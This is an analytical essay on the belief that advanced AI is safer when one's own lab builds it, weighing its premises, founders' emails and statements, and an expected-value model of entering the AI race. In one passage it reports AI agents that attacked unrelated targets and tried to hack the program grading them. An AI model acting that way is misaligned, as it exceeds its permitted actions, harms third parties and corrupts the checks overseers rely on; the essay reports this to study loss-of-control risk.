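# The belief that AI is safer if one's own organization builds it

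## What the belief claims and what it depends on

The own-lab belief is that advanced AI will be safer if one's own organization builds it, or leads in building it, than if rivals do. Leaders of several large AI companies hold some version of this belief, and it is their reason for building a technology they describe as dangerous. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs among the leaders than to leave the lead to developers who care less about safety.

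Askell and her co-authors have safety-focused labs in general in mind. The own-lab belief is narrower, because it gives that role to one's own organization. Someone who cared only about the outcome would be content for another, equally careful lab to lead. OpenAI took roughly this position in its 2018 Charter, stating that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes the claim for his own company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that by building carefully, Anthropic could bring the overall risk from AI below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist. Every version of the belief needs a counterfactual comparison of this kind, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the organization had not entered or had held back.

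### The frontier and the companies on it

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and the few developers able to build them. In November 2026 it included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon, all of which *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed as new that month.

The main developers are these:

- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and grew out of a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010.
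- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later restructured into a for-profit company, at which point, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, it removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.
- Anthropic dates from 2021, when Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded it, as Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, recounts.
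- xAI is the company that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, launched in 2023, less than six months after signing a call for a six-month pause on some AI development, as Fortune (2023) reported; by March 2026 it had lost about a dozen senior engineers, according to Fortune (2026).
- Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion when the chipmaker Nvidia invested in it, as Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported.
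- The leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which publish many of their models for anyone to download.

People who had left OpenAI founded three of these companies. Distrust was part of Musk's reason for founding xAI. Contrary Research describes him as convinced that market incentives had overridden safety at OpenAI, and describes xAI as a challenger that stressed safety and transparency. The belief can therefore increase the number of competing labs, because a founder who stops trusting the existing careful lab has a reason to start another.

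### Four premises

The case for the belief rests on four premises.

1. The inevitability premise: someone will build powerful AI soon whether or not one's own organization takes part.
2. The comparative safety premise: one's own organization would build it with less risk than the rivals it would displace or influence.
3. The frontier premise: a place at the frontier lets the organization put its greater care to use.
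4. The race premise: by taking part, the organization does not speed up or worsen the race by more than its care gains.

The argument depends on all four premises, so it is weaker than any one of them. A person who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). The premises are not independent, and the last two are matters of degree, so the figure only illustrates how quickly moderate doubts add up.

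The belief assumes that the development of advanced AI is inevitable. In its core views on AI safety, Anthropic said it expected fast progress because larger models trained with more computation had improved predictably, the computation behind the largest models was growing tenfold a year, and training still cost far less than a big scientific project such as the Hubble Space Telescope. If progress depends mainly on money and computing power, one company's abstention will not stop the others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the premise: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Karpf argues that regulation shapes what companies find profitable, so a race among lightly regulated firms is a product of policy, which can change.

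Some of the founders now treat only the arrival of powerful AI as inevitable, and its speed and perhaps its ceiling as open. Amodei still thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but he wants companies and governments to limit its pace. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Both positions are a concession, because if companies can agree to lower the pace, they are setting it now, including the one whose founder calls the technology inevitable.

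*Comparative safety.* The danger founders mention most often in this context is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses a partial example from OpenAI, in which a large group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable group with the same faults could do catastrophic harm, and adds that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

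Founders and their staff do not all rank the dangers of AI in the same order, so two labs can each be the safer one by their own standard. Kyle Kosic, who left OpenAI for xAI, told reporters in 2023 that the biggest danger was "monopolization by a couple of entities". To someone with that fear, another competitor makes AI safer, while someone who mainly fears loss of control would see the same competitor as one more chance of an accident.

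The belief requires a lab to be safer than the rivals it would displace or influence, which is a weaker claim than being the safest lab. If the leaders of five labs each think theirs is the safest, at least four are mistaken, but four of them can truthfully claim to be safer than the most careless one. Whether founders who each say "ours is safer" can all be right therefore depends largely on which rival each has in mind. Their agreement is still suspicious, because people judge their own risk to be lower than that of similar others more often than can be true of everyone, a tendency psychologists call comparative optimism. The lab must also still be safer once it has dangerous systems and strong competitors, which may be years after its founding.

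The belief depends partly on the premise that an organization must work at the frontier to influence how AI develops. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". The typical mistake here would be an illusion of control, which means believing one has more influence over an outcome than one has. A chief executive who decides how one company trains and releases its models cannot necessarily steer the industry, though the two may feel alike from inside a leading lab.

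Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to trade caution for speed because each fears falling behind. A new lab can add to that pressure by being good at its work. Rivals see that something is possible and hurry to match it, investors put in more money, and everyone has less time for testing. The size of the effect depends partly on how much the lab reveals. One reader of Anthropic's core views ranked the options from least to most harmful: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors learn about, demonstrating it publicly, and selling it to the public.

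The last two premises are in tension. A lab that can make its rivals more cautious can presumably also make them move faster. Amodei admits that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A defender of the belief who claims that a lab has large influence over safety practice but negligible influence over pace needs to explain the difference.

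### Three routes by which a careful lab could help

The frontier premise covers several quite different plans. They call for different positions in the race, and founders often run them together.

One plan is to finish first, so that the earliest very powerful system comes from a careful developer. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example. Its only goal and only product is a safe superintelligence, and it intends to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. This plan requires a lead long enough for the lab to test its system before a rival catches up. Even then, if a careless lab builds an equally powerful system six months later, the danger has only been delayed by six months, unless the careful lab can use its own system for defense in the meantime. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly.

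Another plan is to influence rivals and governments. Anthropic calls this the "race to the top", in the hope that one developer's good safety practice will push rivals to match it. Amodei says that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, that good practice attracts talented staff whom rivals also want, and that published risk analyses help outsiders oversee the industry. When recruits join because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but one could check whether this happens. Amodei also denies that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so evidence that Anthropic might not finish first would not count against this plan. Amodei thinks a lead helps, but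 that the method works to some extent without one.

The remaining plan is research. Anthropic argued in its core views that large models differ in kind from small ones and that some of their abilities appear suddenly, so safety researchers have to work on large models. This plan requires access to frontier models but not a lead over other labs. One reader of the core views had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company meant to stay near the front without taking the lead, to avoid intensifying the race. Another reader argued that if nobody can predict which abilities will appear in the next larger model, a prudent lab would stop scaling and first learn to explain the models it already has.

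The strength of the case for research also changes over time. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have done little for alignment research, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models available then, and compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, researchers have years of work to do without any larger model. Amodei has also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. If other companies do the same, people could study frontier models without founding a company to build them.

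A lab can fail on one route and succeed on another. A company that always trails the two leaders by a year will never finish first. But if it invents a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and both leaders adopt it, it has made the most powerful systems in the world safer without building any of them. Another company might finish first with a sound system, after a contest so close that its nearest rivals gave up most of their testing to keep pace. It would have succeeded in finishing first safely but done harm through its effect on rivals.

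Askell and colleagues write that commercial success pays for Anthropic's research on frontier models and gives the company more influence on policy and industry norms. A lab that relies on research or influence therefore has to sell competitive products. This ties its plans to the race, because rivals respond to those products.

### Why a motive for the belief does not refute it

The belief is convenient for the people who hold it, because it lets them do absorbing and very well-paid work on a technology they call dangerous and regard that work as a service. They can therefore be suspected of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed rules for everyone, and says this is worth noting even if the concern is genuine. Anthropic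 raised a similar doubt about its own forecast of rapid progress, writing in its core views that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

A motive for holding the belief does not show that it is false. A surgeon earns money by operating, and some patients who hear that they need an operation do need one. Arguing that a belief is false because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. But a motive does make the believer's word weaker evidence. Suppose an outsider gives the comparative safety premise a 40% chance for some lab, and its founder then vouches for it. If the founder would do so 95% of the time when the premise is true and 90% of the time when it is false, the outsider should raise the estimate to about 41%. A reviewer with nothing to gain, who endorses true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, would move the same outsider from 40% to about 73%.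 The founder's assurance should therefore count for almost nothing here, rather than count against the premise. Agreement among many founders adds little, since people who thought another AI lab would make matters worse mostly did not start one.

Motive bears on the truth of the belief in one way. A careful lab has to notice bad news about its own systems and act on it, even when that sets the lab back. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If wishful thinking shaped the decision to enter the race, it may also shape the judgment about when to stop, which would count directly against the comparative safety premise.

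### Which evidence can test which premise

Founders' statements do little to establish whether the premises are true, so the premises need other tests. Their statements over the years mainly show which premises they relied on and whether their reasons changed as their companies grew. Expected-value calculations weigh the comparative safety premise against the race premise by estimating how much safer a lab must be to make up for any speed it adds. Formal models of races, and experiments based on them, are relevant only to the race premise. Psychological studies can measure how often people overrate their own safety and control, but cannot show whether a particular lab has done so.

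The labs' conduct is the most direct test of whether one lab is safer than another, and their record on promises to hold back shows whether they stay careful under competition. Employees know more about this than outsiders, though both those who stay and those who leave have motives that could bias their accounts. How rivals acted after a safety-minded lab entered the field is evidence on the race premise and the hope of influence. The inevitability premise is the hardest to test while the race is still on, but historians can check whether the feared rival in earlier races was really close behind. The argument that democracies must build advanced AI before China rests on the same four premises, applied to a country instead of a company, and in that case outsiders can at least examine whether the rival is determined.

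## What the founders of AI labs have said

### DeepMind and the sale to Google

In 2010, hardly anyone besides DeepMind's founders was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. The founders therefore could not justify their company by pointing to a careless rival. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* that Demis Hassabis expected to have the field to himself for four or five years. The founders worried about safety anyway. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg met at a safety lecture.

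In an online interview that TIME dates to 2011, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance that humans would die out within about a year of the arrival of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should learn to make AI provably safe before trying to build it, Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody yet knew how such a system would work. This is an early form of the frontier premise. Legg also saw its danger, warning that an arms race might follow if companies or governments began to panic in secret.

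Hassabis tried to write safeguards into DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google. He wanted an independent board with the final say on how Google released the lab's AI. By Mallaby's account, Google agreed at first, and the board met once, in 2015. Mallaby calls the meeting a disaster because its chair was Elon Musk, who had set up OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. Three years of secret negotiations followed but failed because Google would not give outsiders a say over its technology.

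Hassabis also obtained a pledge that Google would never put DeepMind's AI to military use. That pledge has since lapsed. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether this was a compromise made for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis denied it, saying that the world had become more dangerous, that anyone could now download nearly comparable models, and that DeepMind had a moral duty to help with cyber defense and biosecurity because it was the best in the world at them. The last reason is close to the belief that AI is safer if one's own organization builds it.

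Hassabis also had a commercial motive for selling DeepMind to Google. *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (Axios, 2026) calls Google "a parent company that prints cash". DeepMind's founders had less need than any later lab to argue that AGI was inevitable, since a lab with no competitors can set its own pace. By April 2026, DeepMind had competitors. Hassabis still spoke of getting AGI "safely over the line", but told a London audience that "we're only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs.

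### The OpenAI emails

Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn startup-like pay, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation", according to the court exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

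Altman stated the inevitability premise outright and took the frontier premise to mean building AI first. He gave no reason for thinking Google dangerous or his own group safer, perhaps because Musk didn't need one. Musk has since said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Altman did not mention the race premise. Even if nobody can stop humanity from ever building AI, another well-funded lab could still change when that happens.

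In their private emails, OpenAI's founders worried more about who would control AGI than about whether anyone could. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In the same email he concluded that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people. Three days earlier, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in its own defense, he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and had asked for "a high sense of urgency". In this case fear of a rival led directly to a faster and more expensive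 contest for staff, an effect that must be absent for the race premise to hold.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power. That July, Ilya Sutskever listed what OpenAI had to do "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It needed the best AI results each year, about eight times as many processors, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage. None of the four items was safety work. Sutskever was writing to a funder about money, so the omission may mean little. But OpenAI had 55 employees at the time, and one of them, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that month that its safety team was himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the interview.

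The plan required a for-profit company, and the founders fell out over who would run it. On September 20, 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and for the same reason they told Musk it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment and did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

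The founders had started the lab two years earlier because they did not trust Google with AGI, and they now distrusted one another with it too. In his defense, Musk had written a week before the letter that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen. He broke off the talks within ten minutes of receiving the letter.

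Musk had left OpenAI's board by February 2018. A few weeks before he left, Brockman made the boldest claim in the correspondence, that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. He also called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. The three-year deadline made this version of the comparative safety premise testable. Three years later nobody had solved safety, and Amodei and his colleagues had left to found Anthropic.

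Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, raised the race premise in a private email. He warned that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google and kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, since Google could copy every advance and apply it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would pay for it to compete, and Musk endorsed the idea, but neither suggested doing less.

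### The split of 2021 and "Core Views"

Mallaby writes that the group that founded Anthropic believed OpenAI was not safe enough, and he sees this as a repeat of the earlier rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind. Alexander traces the break to a dispute about racing. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs to avert a catastrophic arms race and eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. He told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one side's memory after nine years, but it fits the emails from 2017, though Musk and Sutskever were as concerned with money in those emails as Brockman was.

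In 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei hoped that AI labs could agree to cooperate. On a podcast that year, he worried about what would happen once many organizations saw how powerful AI was, and asked, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" He did not yet take the position that AI would be safer if his own organization built it.

"Core Views on AI Safety", which Anthropic published in 2023, gives the new company's reasons for existing without naming OpenAI or any other lab as a danger. A major reason is the need to do safety research on frontier systems, and the argument depends mostly on that premise. The document presents the inevitability of advanced AI as a forecast, saying that the company might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but "we have to prepare for the outcomes we anticipate". It largely assumes that Anthropic is safer than other labs, remarking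 that too much caution would leave "the most safety-conscious research efforts" working on outdated systems.

Anthropic addressed the race premise, which Altman's 2015 email had left out. It acknowledged the risk that safety-motivated research would speed up dangerous technology, calling this a difficult trade-off, and promised public commitments not to develop models beyond certain capabilities unless it could meet safety standards. But it did not estimate how large the speed-up might be. The founders had reason to take the question seriously. Members of the team had worked out how predictably AI improves with size, and had then led the training of GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that convinced much of the industry to build larger models.

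The part of "Core Views" most useful for judging the belief describes three scenarios. If safety is easy, Anthropic expects catastrophe to be unlikely whatever the company does. If safety is moderately difficult, the company can find safe methods and spread them. If safety is close to impossible, its job is to prove this and warn the world's institutions so that they can prevent the development of dangerous AI. A frontier lab therefore does most of its good in the middle scenario. In the worst scenario, it must warn against technology it has spent years helping to advance, and persuade people who have watched it sell that technology. Anthropic concluded that it should act as though the worst scenario might be true until it had enough evidence that it was not. Someone who accepts that rule could also conclude that the company should stay well behind the frontier.

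### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk's argument for xAI in 2023 was close to the one Altman had put to him in 2015. At the company's launch, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so xAI would build it and try to do it well. Google was still a rival, and so now was OpenAI, which in his view had given up safety for profit. Unlike other founders, he explained why his AI would be safer. He said it would seek the truth and be as curious as possible, and that a curious AI would keep humanity around because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. This is a reason to think xAI's AI would be safer than its rivals', but a weak one, because an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as people do with laboratory mice.

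According to the timeline OpenAI published with the emails, Musk agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm, demanded a majority of the shares and full control, left when the others refused, and later started a competitor. In October 2022, months before he founded xAI, Musk texted Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". He had therefore complained about the commercial turn before starting his own company, but by then he had also wanted to run a commercial version of OpenAI himself. The documents support both motives but don't show which was stronger.

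Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. He pointed to commercial pressure as the danger and named no rival. The company's founding statement promised that its business model would shield safety work from that pressure, and the lab would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This seems to reflect a lesson learned, since Sutskever had admitted in 2017 that hopes of a financial return were distorting his judgment. He stated the comparative safety premise and tied it to the company's structure. He gave no argument for inevitability, and the plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible does not address the race premise.

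### Amodei's restatement of November 2026

Amodei gave the fullest version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalls that people used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if building AI meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this was wrong because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to. Misuse depends on what safeguards a developer installs and how it tests them. Loss of control depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it is willing, or required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

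In the theory of change Amodei derives from this, Anthropic would build carefully, argue for suitable laws, and spread its practices to the rest of the industry through a "race to the top". He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because recruits, customers and sometimes journalists reward responsible practices, and rivals copy those practices without anyone directing them to. He insists that he does not mean a race to finish safe AI before careless developers finish theirs.

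That denial separates Amodei's argument from Altman's 2015 email and from Sutskever's company, both of which depend on finishing first. His argument also goes further than "Core Views". In 2023 Anthropic's case was mainly that it needed access to large models to study them, while in 2026 Amodei claims an effect on every other developer. An effect of that size could justify a great deal of acceleration, but it is much harder to establish. He has also returned to his 2017 position that labs and governments should agree on limits. He proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Most of this legislation would be unnecessary if market rewards were enough to make rivals careful.

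One weak point in the argument is the step from how AI is built to who builds it. If the risk depends on developers' choices, any developer could make the right ones, and Anthropic's existence lowers the risk only if it chooses better than the others would have, or gets them to choose better. Amodei says the company's record validates its strategy. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and in the same essay he announces a delay in training its next model. Such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than any statement, but they do not show that the total risk is lower than it would have been without Anthropic.

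Amodei has not entirely given up the goal of being first. One reason he gives for rejecting a halt is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He has dropped the idea of a race to finish among companies but kept it among countries, and a company in the leading country can use the race among countries to justify much of what it would have done in a race among companies.

### A succession of labs founded on distrust

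The table sorts the founding arguments by premise. "Taken for granted" means that the founders relied on a premise without arguing for it.

| Lab and date of the argument | Premises stated | Premises taken for granted | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010–2014 | Frontier | Comparative safety | No rival lab |
| OpenAI, 2015–2018 | Inevitability, frontier; comparative safety by 2018 | Race | Google and DeepMind |
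| Anthropic, 2023 | Inevitability, frontier; race, as a trade-off | Comparative safety | No lab by name |
| xAI, 2023 | Inevitability, comparative safety | Frontier, race | OpenAI and Google |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Comparative safety, frontier | Inevitability, race | Commercial pressure |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All four | None | Careless developers, authoritarian states |

Only Anthropic's founders dealt openly with the race premise, although the emails show that OpenAI's founders had heard the objection. After DeepMind, the founders of every new lab justified it partly by citing the faults of an earlier one. Mallaby describes OpenAI's founding as "a competitive safety thing" and says each lab began with the idea that it would be the safer one.

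The innocent explanation is that the earlier labs deserved the distrust, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Google refused independent oversight of DeepMind. OpenAI turned itself into a for-profit company and dropped the word "safely" from its mission. Employees who left expecting such changes were right to expect them.

The case against Hassabis looks weaker. In the years when OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship under him, he was trying to persuade Google to give outsiders the final say over his own lab's technology. Musk was unusually well placed to know this, because he had chaired the only meeting of the board meant to provide that outside control. This account comes from Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and admires him, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the outcome supports Altman's worry about Google more than Musk's worry about Hassabis.

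Distrust alone also does not explain why someone founds a frontier lab. Christiano, the other half of OpenAI's safety team in 2017, left in 2021 as well and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%, but he started a nonprofit for alignment research. Anthropic's founders differed from him in believing that they had to build frontier models themselves, and OpenAI's failings are not evidence for that belief.

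If the distrust of earlier labs was justified, it is also a reason to distrust the next one. OpenAI's founders, like DeepMind's, had meant to be careful, and people who knew the organization well came to think that money and competition had changed it. Anyone who starts another lab for this reason has to explain why the same pressures will not change theirs. The best answer is that founders learn from the previous failure and build differently. Hassabis relied on a contract with a parent company, so Altman and Musk chose an independent nonprofit. When the nonprofit could not raise enough money, it turned to investors, and Sutskever then designed a company without products. These differences are real, but each design addressed the previous failure, and a company without products still needs investors.

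### What such documents can show

Private emails are better evidence of motive than public statements because the people writing them did not expect strangers to read them. OpenAI's launch announcement promised to spread AI technology widely, and a reader who had only that text would have taken openness for a principle. But in December 2015 Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. Three weeks later, in an email that Musk answered with "Yup", Sutskever wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AGI came closer, and that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment.

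Emails can be sales pitches too. Altman's May 2015 email asked Musk, who was very rich and already afraid of AI, to consider a new project. The selection of emails is also partisan. Musk's lawyers filed the ones that helped his case, and OpenAI published others to show that he had wanted a for-profit company all along. The most trustworthy passages are those that embarrass the people who wrote them, such as Sutskever and Brockman's confession about money.

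The documents refute the cynical theory that lab leaders invented the danger of AI to promote their products. Alexander points out that Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology, and Mallaby dates Musk's fear to 2012. People outside the labs share this fear. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

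None of this shows that the founders were right to build AI themselves, since a person can sincerely fear AI for years and still reason badly about who should build it. Amodei feared AI by 2013, but he was hoping for cooperation among labs in 2017 and had his own company only in 2021. In his email to Musk, Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and he proposed a new lab within two sentences.

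## The expected-value case for joining the race

An expected-value calculation can supply the steps that Altman's 2015 email to Musk left out. It weights each possible outcome by its probability and compares the total risk of catastrophe if a new lab enters the race with the risk if it stays out. By this reasoning, entering could make a catastrophe less likely overall even if the lab has a real chance of causing one itself.

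Some people who work at the labs think the only viable justification for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that someone else might build it instead. The philosopher Carlsmith, who took a job at Anthropic despite his concerns, gives this view in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he concludes that the medical and economic benefits do not justify building superintelligence with present knowledge of how to make it safe.

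### The break-even condition

The calculation needs five quantities.

- *r* is the average risk of catastrophe if a rival leads and the entrant has stayed out.
- *k* is the entrant's own risk if it leads, as a fraction of *r*. A lab half as risky as its average rival has a *k* of 0.5.
- *s* is the entrant's chance of leading.
- *a* is the proportional rise in the rivals' risk that comes from a faster race.
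- *b* is the proportional fall in the rivals' risk that comes from the entrant's good influence.

If the entrant stays out, the total risk is *r*. If it enters, it leads with probability *s*, and the risk is then *kr*. With probability 1 − *s* a rival still leads, but the rival's risk has changed to *r*(1 + *a* − *b*). The total risk after entry is therefore

*r*[*sk* + (1 − *s*)(1 + *a* − *b*)].

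Entry lowers the risk only if this total is less than *r*. Dividing both sides by *r* and rearranging gives

(1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*) < *s*(1 − *k*).

The right side is the gain from having a safer lab in the lead, multiplied by the chance of getting there. The left side is the net harm the entrant causes through its effect on rivals, in the cases where one of them still leads. The average danger, *r*, no longer appears on either side, so someone who thinks AI carries a 1% risk and someone who thinks it carries a 50% risk can agree about whether a given lab should enter, though the second person will care much more about the answer.

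The condition also distinguishes between plans that founders conflate. A lab with no chance of leading (*s* = 0) lowers the risk only if its good influence exceeds its effect on the race. Anthropic's "race to the top" could meet that requirement even if Anthropic never leads. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing and intends to finish first, so its case depends almost entirely on *s* and *k*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rivals' average risk is 20%, the entrant's chance of leading is 25%, and the net race effect, *a* − *b*, is 10%, so that the rivals' risk rises from 20% to 22%. If the entrant is half as risky as its rivals (*k* = 0.5), the total risk after entry is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 22%, or 19%, which is one percentage point lower than before. If the entrant is actually only a tenth safer (*k* = 0.9), the total is 0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 22%, or 21%, which is one point higher.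 Entry reduces the total risk only if *k* is below 0.7.

The table gives the largest net race effect that a lab can cause and still do no harm overall.

| Chance of leading | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.7 | *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

In every row, moving *k* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the tolerable race effect to a fifth. At a 25% chance of leading, it falls from 16.7% to 3.3%. The conclusion therefore depends on *k*, the number a lab is worst placed to judge about itself. Outsiders can roughly estimate a lab's chance of leading from whose models are best and who can pay for the next one. The lab's relative safety is harder to see from outside, and the insiders who can see it best have the strongest reasons to judge it favorably. They also have to predict it, because *k* describes the lab as it will be when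 it leads, with rivals close behind and investors to satisfy.

The calculation compares the entrant with the average rival, but it leaves out the effect of taking staff from an existing lab, which may be the most careful one. If the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had been keeping OpenAI careful, their departure raised OpenAI's risk, and *a* should include that increase.

### What a careful lab could do

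Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest general case for having a careful lab at the frontier. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board for four years. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and tells listeners to take that into account. His 2023 essay *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* lists successful but careful AI projects as one of four ways to reduce the risk. He called this approach "highly controversial" and noted that his readers often assumed it did more harm than good.

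In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Karnofsky described what such a lab could do in the short run. It could raise a lot of money and spend it on safety research. It would probably influence how governments regulate AI. Its staff would know the strongest models well enough to design tests for dangerous abilities, and newcomers could learn the field there. These benefits would add to *b* even if the lab were not in the lead.

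In his account, leading becomes important once AI systems can do research about as well as people. A developer could then run huge numbers of them, and a great deal would depend on what it had them do first. A careful developer would have them work on making the next systems safe, while a careless one would have them build stronger systems or do whatever paid best. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a few months of such safety work might equal thousands of years of human research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. If so, a short lead held by a careful developer could make *k* very small. But the plan relies on AI systems to make their successors trustworthy when nobody yet fully trusts the systems themselves, and Karnofsky conceded there was "a lot to hate about this idea".

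He also said that such a lab could do harm by using up talent and money that might have done more good elsewhere, and by leaving everyone less time to work out what was happening. In the playbook he admitted that he saw no failsafe way to decide how far to trust a lab's leaders. He wrote that until AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, a lab can always argue that it must move fast and raise money now to do good later.

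By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that he had once doubted whether a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. He now thought that Anthropic was doing both, though he added that "this may not last". He said a lab might influence rivals who do not share its fears by developing a safety measure and then reducing its burden enough that they can adopt it without falling behind. One example is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to make it harder for users to bypass a model's restrictions. It took a good deal of effort to get them to work at all, and more to reduce the burden of using them.

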